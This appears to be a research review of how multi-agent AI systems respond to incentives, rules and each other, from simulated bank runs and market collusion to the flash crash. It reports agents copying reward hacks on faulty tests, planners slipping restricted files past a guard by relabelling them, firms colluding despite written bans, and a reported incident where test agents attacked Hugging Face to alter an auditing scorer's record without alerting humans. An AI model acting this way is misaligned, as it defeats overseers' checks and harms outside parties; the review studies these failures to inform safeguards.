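### Bad luck and private information

Next, the researchers made the payoff from staying risky by basing it on a return of 2 with probability θ and zero otherwise, which left the average unchanged. In theory this should not affect an agent that cares only about its average payoff, and the LLM agents hardly changed their behaviour. But the Q-learning agents kept redeeming until θ reached roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying was always better.

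This happens because of how the agents learn. After each round, a Q-learning agent in this experiment moves its estimate one-tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody redeems and the agent correctly values staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row reduce that estimate to about 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct its estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

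The bias was weaker when investors recovered part of their money after a default. When they recovered 0.75 instead of nothing, the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only delayed the drift towards redemption.

In a third version, each agent received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. This is the global game of Morris and Shin, which predicts that agents in this fund will redeem if their estimate is below about 0.57. The LLM agents now all reasoned that the others would follow such a cutoff, and their behaviour was close to the prediction on average. In one round with θ at 0.55, 16 of the 30 redeemed, compared with the 21 or 22 that the formula implies. The Q-learning agents matched the theory when the estimates were accurate but redeemed too often when the estimates were inaccurate.

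Kazinnik, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), says that LLM agents bring more stability but less predictability, while Q-learning agents bring more coordination but more risk. That may be too general, because the LLM agents were quite predictable when they had private estimates. The disagreement among LLM agents may also be particular to R1. The 2025 draft of *Ex Machina* used two OpenAI models, and the agents running one of them, o3-mini, switched from redeeming to staying almost in unison when the fund's assets were easy to sell.

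The wording of the prompt also affected the agents' choices. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and redemptions and called the choices A and B, fewer agents took the cautious option. The researchers suspect that training makes models more risk-averse when a prompt mentions money. They did not test this explanation, but the result is a reason to expect the same model to behave differently when the same incentives appear in a different setting.

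### Rumours that spread between banks

Agents in these two studies mostly reacted to accounts, payoffs and formal commitments. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, let agents read one another's posts. They simulated three banks with 50 depositors each, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank in March 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to decide whether each depositor would withdraw and what it would post, and Twitter data from the crisis to set how posts spread.

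In the main LLM simulation, withdrawals reached 30% at Silicon Valley Bank and 40% at First Republic, and both failed. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but the researchers had scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline and set a lower failure threshold for it, so the match is weak evidence that the agents behaved like real depositors.

Rajan and Ruaño ran a larger set of 4,900 simulations to examine how trouble spread to First Republic. They switched the channels on and off, with 20 simulations for each combination.

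| Channels between the banks' depositors | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News of the first bank's trouble | 5% |
| Social network among depositors | 5% |
| Depositors with accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social network | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

The channels did far more damage together than separately. Shared depositors spread alarm from one bank to the other, and well-connected accounts then spread it further. The news channel had a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survived and above which it usually failed.

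Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced the same pattern. The contagion therefore came mainly from the structure of the simulation, and would probably appear with any agents that respond to alarm. The prompt also told the LLM agents that they were more likely to withdraw if their neighbours were worried or many people had just withdrawn. The study shows how far withdrawals can spread among agents with this tendency, but it can't show that LLM agents have the tendency without being told.

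### Panic compared with theory

Whether AI agents panic more than theory predicts depends on the theory and the agents. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a run is one of two equilibria, so no number of runs in FRAIL would contradict it. Morris and Shin's rule gives a firmer prediction. If FRAIL's depositors chose only once and each treated every possible number of withdrawals by the others as equally likely, then under the game's parameters staying would be worth about 0.90 on average and leaving almost 1. The rule therefore predicts a run, and by that standard the runs in the basic game were not excessive.

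In the easier version of the game, the same calculation makes staying and leaving about equally good, yet 17 of 20 banks failed. Depositors in the real game also had a reason to watch for a round before deciding, because the bank could pay out at most 3.75 units a round and so could not become insolvent before the third round. Waiting was risky, though, because a depositor who joined a long queue later might not get out. These agents were probably somewhat more cautious than is optimal in theory, but the calculation is too simple to confirm this.

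Rajan and Ruaño appear to have reversed a global game's prediction for Silicon Valley Bank. They report predicted withdrawals of more than 99%, which would make their agents look calm by comparison. But in their formula, depositors withdraw if their estimate of the bank's strength is below 0.251. Rajan and Ruaño put its actual strength at 0.93, so almost nobody should withdraw.

Their comparison of insured and uninsured depositors is more useful. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, and insured ones at 34.5%. (Both rates are hard to reconcile with the lower totals for most of the banks, so they probably measure decisions to withdraw, not money paid out.) An insured depositor with nothing to lose has no reason to run, so 34.5% suggests more panic than theory allows. Deposit insurance may protect a bank less well if depositors' agents react to alarming posts without considering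 whether the depositors' money is at risk.

### Copies of one model

None of the three studies compares a group of identical agents with a mixed group in the same run. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave pairs of people or LLMs open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When different answers earned the reward, the copies matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairing different models reduced matching in both cases.

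A shared model therefore makes it easier for agents to choose the same action, but that action may be the wrong one. Copies of DeepSeek kept FRAIL's bank open every time, while copies of GPT-5.6 Sol closed it in every trial that had no arrangement. Mixing models might have saved some of the GPT banks and endangered the DeepSeek one. A bank can survive if six or seven cautious depositors leave, so a mixture would probably make the result less extreme, though nobody has tested this.

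Copies of a model also don't always agree, as R1's divided investors showed. When agents name a city, one answer usually stands out, but the fund game had two reasonable answers, the safe one and the best joint one, and the prompt favoured neither. The private estimates gave agents a common way of reasoning, which brought their choices closer together even though each had different information.

Agents can easily coordinate on the good outcome when mistakes do no lasting damage. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) gave ten copies of a small model a repeated game in which the group did well only if every agent took part. The agents reached the good outcome almost regardless of how much of one another's past choices they could see. Each round of the game started with the same payoffs, whereas a withdrawal from FRAIL's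 bank permanently weakened it.

### From withdrawals to unsafe behaviour

All of these agents were deciding whether to withdraw money, so applying the results to safety rules is an inference. The most useful lesson is that an operator should secure commitments from enough agents to keep compliance above the threshold before trouble starts. In the repair market, that would mean binding 51 of the 100 agents to run the check whatever happened.

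The hot stove effect suggests a different danger for agents that learn from their own results. An agent that runs every check may still lose a large client now and then through bad luck. It might learn from these losses that checking isn't worthwhile and stop, after which it would seldom discover its mistake. An operator could reduce this risk by compensating careful agents for such losses, much as partial repayment after a default made the Q-learning investors less likely to redeem.

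Commitments to behave safely are also harder to enforce than commitments to leave money in a bank. FRAIL's software could block a withdrawal because it controlled the accounts. A marketplace could refuse to release a repair until the agent had run a safety check, but it would have more trouble making the agent run the check carefully.

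## Experiments on rules, penalties and imitation among AI agents

FRAIL's depositors could not break their commitments. Other experiments let agents break the rules, and vary either what agents gain by doing so or what they see other agents do.

### What makes selfish models cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas against one another, including the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. In a single round with no further arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always made the selfish choice.

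The researchers then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Under repetition, the same players met again. Under reputation, players changed partners each round but could see how a new partner had behaved before. Under mediation, a player could let a neutral program choose for it, according to a plan that everyone knew. Under contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each did.

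The scores in this table run from 0, if everyone is selfish, to 100, if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which owners gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Arrangement | Average score | After owners switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | Not tested |
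| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Theory does not explain these differences. Tewolde and colleagues show that full cooperation and universal selfishness can both be equilibria under each of these arrangements. In the experiment, proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists was a poor guide to how often models settled on it.

Reputation did badly partly because models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A scheme that relies on agents valuing their reputation would not work well with these models.

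The researchers also varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9. With their payoffs, repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if that chance is at least 0.5, so it should have worked equally well throughout, and it did. Reputation worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what theory suggests. The researchers did not try values below 0.5, where cooperation should break down, so the experiment provides little evidence about stress. Each combination of models also played only three times.

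### A market with planted defectors

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds under growing pressure. Each agent could make only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from every unit of the other two that it consumed. An agent that received an offer could trade honestly, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

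From round 51, the researchers added simple programs that always cheated. There were 4 at first, then 8, and finally 16, or 47% of the market. The table gives average earnings for the original agents.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
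| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market with messages alone did not collapse, even when almost half of its members were cheats, but its earnings fell by 11%. Every agent kept a record of who had cheated it, so cheats already risked losing future trade, as in a repeated game.

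Four arrangements did worse than messages alone from the start, before there were any defectors, so their main problem was the burden of using them. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under messages alone. Punishment failed instead because agents left it to one another. An agent could spend 1 to make a cheat lose 3, which helped everyone else but left the punisher poorer. A safety scheme that expects agents to police one another at their own expense could fail in the same way.

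Mediation did best, but only partly through incentives. Agents had a reason to hand a trade to the mediator, and once both sides had done so, the software prevented either from cheating. The mediator was also free and never failed, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

In the mediation condition only, Ng and Shen next replaced the simple cheats with language models that tried to wreck the market. The most damaging attackers cited real trades and invented motives for them, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Agents could check the trades but not the motives. In the first 50 rounds of this attack, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, and earnings over the whole run fell by 13%.

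An earlier version of the attack raised earnings by 14%. The researchers think those attackers served as extra trading partners. But they ran each condition only once, so a rise or fall of that size might be due to chance. The gap between mediation and punishment is probably real, but the order of the arrangements in the middle of the table could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

### When the mechanism is only a description

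*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,535 realistic dilemmas, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. The models took the action best for both sides 61% of the time.

For six of the models, the researchers then added a description of one of five arrangements: non-binding messages, binding contracts, penalties, side payments, or a mediator who privately recommends an action. They wrote each description in four styles. From a baseline of 62%, the share of socially best choices rose by only 3 percentage points with contracts, but by 31 with a mediator.

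The models read that a penalty or a mediator existed and chose once, and no software carried out any of these arrangements. The mediator's success is also hard to explain as a response to incentives. A recommendation doesn't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, so a purely selfish player would ignore it. But with a mediator, models failed in only about 7% of the 1,535 scenarios, 490 of which were prisoner's dilemmas. Even if every failure was in a prisoner's dilemma, the models must have cooperated in more than three-quarters of those. They seem to have treated the mediator's advice as an instruction.

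In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Contracts raised crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised them to 26%, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. Swerving is a strategic substitute, meaning that a driver has less reason to do it when the other driver is expected to. Assuring agents that others will be careful can encourage recklessness in such cases, but it encourages care when safe actions are complements, meaning that each agent has more reason to be safe when others are. An operator would need to know which kind of situation its agents were in before publishing evidence that compliance is high.

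Drawing attention to the incentives made models more selfish. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When models saw only the numbers, they made the selfish choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An operator that explains its rewards and fines in detail might therefore lose some of the cooperation that agents would have shown without them.

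### Obeying a rule when it costs more

The payoffs in these dilemmas stayed fixed, but Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, reports an experiment called POLIS that made obedience steadily less rewarding. A planning agent had to get a restricted file processed, either by a specialist inside its own organisation or by a better one outside. It was allowed to send the file outside only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised clean-up. The reward for using the outside specialist was 10, or 9 with approval, while the reward for using the internal one fell from 10 to 8, then 5, then 2.

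When the planner's instructions had no rule against outside transfers, forbidden transfers rose from 0% to 20.8% as the internal pay fell. The published totals imply about 12, 14 and 20 forbidden transfers per 96 episodes at the three lower rates of pay. The approval route always paid 9, so skipping approval gained the planner exactly 1 at all three rates. That constant gain is consistent with the first jump, from none to 12, but doesn't explain the later rise to 20, which suggests that some planners overlooked the approval route and compared only the other two.

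A short written rule reduced forbidden transfers from 12% to 7% overall, but the rate still rose by about 4 percentage points with each pay cut. Two stricter controls had no violations at any pay level, in 384 episodes each. One was a detailed prompt, under which planners never tried to break the rule. The other was a software guard that checked the file's original restrictions. Planners tried to get past the guard in 51 episodes and failed every time, then finished the job legally in 44 of them.

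A weaker guard checked only the file's current label. In some scenarios a planner could change that label by reformatting the file, and 22 forbidden transfers got through this way. DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of them without being asked to look for a loophole.

The two successful controls were tested against a mild temptation, since breaking the rule never gained more than 1 over the best legal route. The true violation rate could also be as high as about 1%, even with zero violations in 384 episodes. Although POLIS is described as a multi-agent study, only one language model made decisions in each of these episodes, so the results don't show whether agents influence one another.

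Agents can also break rules even when the reward for doing so has not increased. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps or made the agents' tools unreliable, and the agents then broke more of their constraints. Some of these failures may have been ordinary mistakes, because the tasks had also become harder. But an operator who monitored only the payoffs would have missed this stress.

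### A written ban and an enforced one

POLIS's detailed prompt worked very well, but a written rule was much less effective in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI-run firms chose how much of two products to make. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each concentrated on one product, a form of cooperation that hurts customers. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, using three models alone and in pairs.

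| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded somewhat more with it than without it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that warnings often failed when agents could still gain by exploiting others and nothing in the environment prevented it.

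The difference from POLIS may arise because the POLIS prompt named a single forbidden act and pointed to a legal option that paid nearly as much. A firm told not to divide the market, by contrast, has to recognise a pattern that builds up over many rounds, and it loses profit if it stops.

The enforced rules were meant to make the expected penalty at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. Software checked the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum. In rare cases it suspended a firm. The fines did not shrink when the other firm colluded too, so this counts as enforcement by the same reasoning as dollar stakes with outside inspectors.

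Even so, many firms broke the rules first and changed their behaviour later. The system issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty. An operator could accept early violations of pricing rules, but not an action that does irreversible harm the first time.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers measured collusion by concentrated output, which the software also punished, so firms that colluded in another way would have looked honest. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it. The researchers didn't test the same notices without fines, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fines.

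### Penalties for agents that can't respond

Simulations by Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, seem to show the opposite. In their framework, SWARM, strict rules cut a market's total welfare by 40% but left its toxicity (the average estimated chance that an accepted transaction is harmful) unchanged at 0.30.

The comparison is unfair because the strictly governed market had two extra agents, one opportunistic and one hostile, and harmful transactions there did more damage. Holding toxicity steady in a worse population might even count as a success.

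Tests that changed one rule at a time are more informative. Raising the chance of an audit from 0% to 50% barely affected toxicity and reduced welfare by about 5%. Charging agents for all the harm they caused lowered total welfare from +262 to −67 and did not change toxicity. But nearly all these agents followed fixed scripts that penalties could not change, so the results show how much penalties reduce welfare when they don't deter anyone.

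A rule that temporarily froze harmful agents could work without persuading them. At its best setting, it lowered toxicity from about 0.33 to 0.30, though welfare fell by about a quarter. A stricter setting cut welfare by about three-quarters and left toxicity at about 0.33.

Scripted agents that kept their harm just under the limit also escaped the freeze. Real models may go right up to a limit more often when they know where it is. In a second POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of a common pool, and the system capped every request at 30. When the cap was hidden, none of the 256 requests from selfish agents that needed less than 30 was for exactly 30. When the agents could see the cap, 7 were. Among agents told to maximise the group's welfare, showing the cap raised the number from 2 to 16. Adding one sentence that told agents to request only what they needed reduced both numbers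 to zero. The effect is small, but it supports the advice in *Distributional AGI Safety* to keep exact triggers secret.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents may also break a rule because they have seen another agent break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test.

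Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

This table gives results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
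|---|---|
| Empty record, nothing about acceptance | 6% |
| No cheat, but a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, with that sentence | 96% |
| A cheat first accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence | 64% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 21% |

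The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats even though it was a copy of the model it was reviewing, so a shared model does not always mean shared blind spots. But catching a cheat did not prevent further cheating, because a third of the agents who then saw it in the record cheated too.

Models differed greatly in how they responded to seeing one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate jumped from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's started higher, at 17%, but reached only 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which another Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

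Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task, so the 94% figure may not apply to agents in general. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a single faulty test that honest code could not pass.

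### Incentive or imitation

An operator needs to know why the agents cheated to choose the right remedy. If the check rewards cheating, the operator should improve the check. If agents are copying cheating they see, the operator should hide the cheating from them or warn them about it.

Incentives clearly played some part. A single sentence about how acceptance worked raised cheating from 6% to 44%, even though agents had no example of cheating to copy. The sentence offered no money or points, and agents whose code passed received only the label "accepted". Vaid thinks the label works as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning.

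Copying also mattered, since 64% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat without that sentence. They probably learned from the example that a cheat would work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and seeing two more added only 4 points. The number of cheats should have mattered more if agents had been following the majority. One working example could be enough to prompt cheating in Vaid's experiments, whereas an agent's choice in the repair market depends on how many others are careless.

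Rejection probably had a weak effect because the automatic check also rejected honest code, since correct code always failed the faulty test. An agent that expected its cheat to be rejected therefore lost nothing compared with an honest agent, apart from breaking a rule. It could also run the tests and see that the cheat passed. A cleaner experiment would accept honest reports of the faulty test and reject cheats. If agents still copied cheats, imitation would be the better explanation.

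Until someone runs that experiment, an operator should probably address both causes. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which removes the reward for cheating. Starting each task with a fresh agent may reduce copying. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

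Warnings from honest teammates also worked, but mainly before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had accepted. In teams with one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These warnings were messages in the team's chat; a note in the shared record had almost no effect.

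Peer auditing needs more than agents that are willing to report cheating. In a 2026 case study of AI research teams, described by Vaid, Paglieri and colleagues saw agents report a cheat to the group, but the agents had no tools to stop it spreading. An operator could let such agents suspend the acceptance of work until someone had checked it. But agents could misuse that power against honest rivals, so an outside inspector would still have to judge the complaints.

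## Records of autonomous agents in real systems

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Hammond and colleagues cite as a warning about fast agents, also shows what automated traders did when a service they supplied for profit came under stress. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Buyers and sellers of E-minis rarely arrive at the same moment, so other traders, called market makers, buy from one and sell to the next, hoping to profit from the difference in price. Fast trading programs did much of this trading. No rule required them to continue, because the E-mini market, unlike the U.S. share markets, imposed no duties on market makers.

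### Liquidity supplied for profit

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it tried to sell about 900 in the next, so heavier trading made it sell faster. One of the regulators' lessons, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, was that high volume does not mean a market can absorb large orders.

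The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini transactions on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, and the three days before. The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the 75,000 that one fund set out to sell. The fastest intermediaries did not change how they traded as prices fell, although slower market makers did. Both groups still bought more than they sold during the fall.

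The fastest traders behaved as they had on calm days, when they had never held large positions either, so they do not seem to have abandoned the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Huang and Wang that explains how a crash can still happen. Staying ready to trade is expensive, so intermediaries keep too little capacity for a rare flood of orders, and prices can collapse without any bad news. AI agents that reliably run safety checks in normal times might likewise lack the capacity for a sudden surge in work.

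Withdrawal was clearer in the share markets. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that some firms' automated systems shut down in reaction to the fall in the index market, and traders then had to decide what to do. Some market makers there had a duty to quote prices continuously, but it was of little use in the crash because it did not require a reasonable price. They had met it partly with "stub quotes", such as one cent or $100,000, at which they never expected to trade. Once better offers had disappeared, some orders went through at those prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

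### What the pauses changed

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds because pending orders could have moved the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but not trade. When the market reopened, prices stabilised and soon began to recover, even though the fund still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell. The timing suggests that the pause gave buyers a chance to return, though a single case can't prove this.

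Individual shares had no such protection that day. None of the market-wide circuit breakers triggered, according to extracts Benzinga published from the regulators' report. Many firms had their own pauses, which responded to different market signals. A firm's own pause protects that firm but removes offers that other traders may need, whereas an exchange-wide pause stops buyers and sellers together. This is a reason to give an AI market one shared circuit breaker rather than rely on each owner to stop its own agents.

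In May 2010 testimony, the SEC's chairman described a new rule that would pause trading in a share if its price moved beyond a set limit. Regulators also considered resetting the market-wide circuit breakers. These measures constrained trading directly and did not depend on making it more profitable to supply liquidity.

The exchanges also cancelled trades more than 60% away from earlier prices, but let many other badly priced trades stand. The regulators noted that firms may be less willing to trade if they don't know which trades will stand. Operators of AI agents would face a similar problem if they waited until after a crisis to decide which penalties to reverse.

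The firms may have withdrawn because others were leaving, as in a run, or independently, because prices were falling. Both probably played a part, since each withdrawal left fewer buyers and could push prices down far enough to trigger another firm's pause. The same question arises for an attack by AI agents in 2026, which has more detailed records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, and 684 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident and counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,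 2026).

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out answers that would count as correct, but they had read that the test's scorer would also audit their methods, so they looked for ways to mislead the scorer or alter the record of their work. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 appeared to be seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

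OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform this audit, so the attack could not improve the agents' scores. The threat of an audit should have discouraged cheating, but it gave the agents a reason to attack an outside company.

For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to get further into Hugging Face's systems, the share rose above 90%. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did or refused to join. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human.

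### When an audit gives agents a reason to attack

In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) examines when such an attack benefits the attacker. In a mean field game, many small, interchangeable participants respond to the group's combined behaviour rather than to individuals.

Suppose an agent has a correct answer that it obtained improperly. If the scorer audits the record, the answer will fail unless the agent can first alter that record, so attacking may help. If there is no audit, the answer will pass anyway, and attacking only adds a risk that someone will shut the agent down. Let π be the agent's estimate of the chance of an audit. Attacking can pay only when

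π × (individual reach + collective reach) > (1 − π) × hazard.

Individual reach is an agent's own ability to alter the record, and hazard is the danger it sees in attacking. Collective reach is what the group can do to the record, and it grows with the number of agents on the board and with how much each values helping the rest. Rearranging gives the threshold that π must exceed before any agent attacks:

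hazard / (hazard + individual reach + collective reach).

If these values are 1, 1 and 2, the threshold is 0.25. Tripling the hazard raises it to 0.5. If nobody can alter the record, both kinds of reach are zero and the threshold is 1, so an agent with any doubt about the audit does not attack.

Crossing the threshold doesn't mean every agent attacks. In the first example, some may attack when π is between 0.25 and 0.5, and all eventually attack when π is above 0.5.

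Agents that can reach the evidence have more reason to tamper with it when they expect an audit, which reverses the usual effect of detection. A dollar stake with outside inspectors therefore counts as enforcement only if agents can't change what the inspectors see.

An operator could prevent the attack by announcing that there would be no audit, but the test could then not detect cheating. The operator could instead make attacking riskier, for example by planting decoy credentials that raise an alarm when an agent uses them. This would deter agents only if they believed in the risk, and they might stop believing in it if they watched others attack for days without consequence. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, about a week after activity on the board had died down.

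Graber prefers an unalterable record because the operator then doesn't need to know how strongly agents believe in the audit. Graber admits that this result is almost true by definition, since agents in the model can gain only by altering the record. Real agents had other motives, so an unalterable record might not have stopped them. In the same group of 100, 89 also hoped to find a solution or records of other agents' work, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.

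### Testing the model on the incident

Graber gave the model the actual arrival and finishing times of 1,206 agents and adjusted five other numbers to fit the attack.

| Feature | Record | First model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% |
| When half of those on the board were attacking | About 09:30 UTC, 11 July | Same time |
| Early share attacking | Steady at 22% for 32 hours | No steady period |
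| Late share attacking | 92% | At most 77% |
| New attackers in the busiest hour | 100 | 309 |
| Median running time left on arrival | Attackers 26 hours, others 7 | Attackers 18 hours, others 14 |

The model roughly matched the scale and timing but did not match the rest. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable parameters and no theory of behaviour fit cumulative participation more closely.

Graber then let attackers make discoveries that increased their reach, so more attackers would bring faster progress and a stronger reason to attack. This feedback sometimes produced two equilibria, one with no attack and one with a widespread attack. But when the model allowed one discovery, it typically came 11 hours after the surge it should have caused. With gradual progress, the delay was about 20 hours, because agents that expected progress waited for others to make it.

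If only attackers can discover a new capability, the prospect of discovering it can't start an attack, but it can, in principle, sustain one at levels of belief too low to have started it. A safeguard that would prevent an attack may therefore fail to stop one already under way.

The next version used the recorded times of six actual discoveries. It matched the total number of attackers, the timing and the high late share. Attackers again had much more running time left than the others. But because every agent held the same belief about the audit, at least 260 joined in a single hour. Letting agents learn of each discovery at different times spread out the surge but did not produce the steady early minority.

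Giving agents different beliefs did produce it. In the final version, agents don't know when discoveries will come and don't affect one another. An agent attacks if it thinks the chance of an audit is above a threshold. Each discovery doubles individual reach, which lowers this threshold from 91% before the first discovery to 56% after the third and 14% after the sixth. Agents that put the chance above 91% attack from the beginning, and those that put it below 14% never attack. If it ignores possible further discoveries, an agent that puts the chance at 60% joins after the third.

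This version matched five of the six features and had about half the error of the S-shaped curve. Its late share was still 83%, compared with 92% in the record.

### A run or a common shock

Graber argues that the jump in participation on 11 July was not a run, although it looked like one. In the first model, attacks are strategic substitutes over the relevant range, because more attackers bring a shared solution closer and make waiting more attractive. In the final model, agents don't respond to one another at all, but the result still looks like a run because public discoveries push the threshold below different agents' beliefs.

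The remedy depends on why agents stop running safety checks. Suppose 60 of 100 agents stop after an announcement. If the other 40 are likely to follow because they see the 60 stop, hiding those lapses or binding enough agents in advance to keep checking could prevent the spread. If the announcement itself makes checking unprofitable, neither measure helps, and every agent that is free to stop will do so. The operator would then have to restore the reward or enforce the check.

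The timing of the attack fits both explanations. Two discoveries on 10 July hardly changed participation, which suggests that news alone was not enough, although those discoveries may not have lowered the threshold far enough. After the discovery at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, 8 agents joined in the hour from 05:00, then 38, 74 and 100 in the next three hours. Agents could have been copying one another, as in Vaid's experiments, or they could have needed time to read the news. Another discovery during the fourth hour could also have contributed to the increase.

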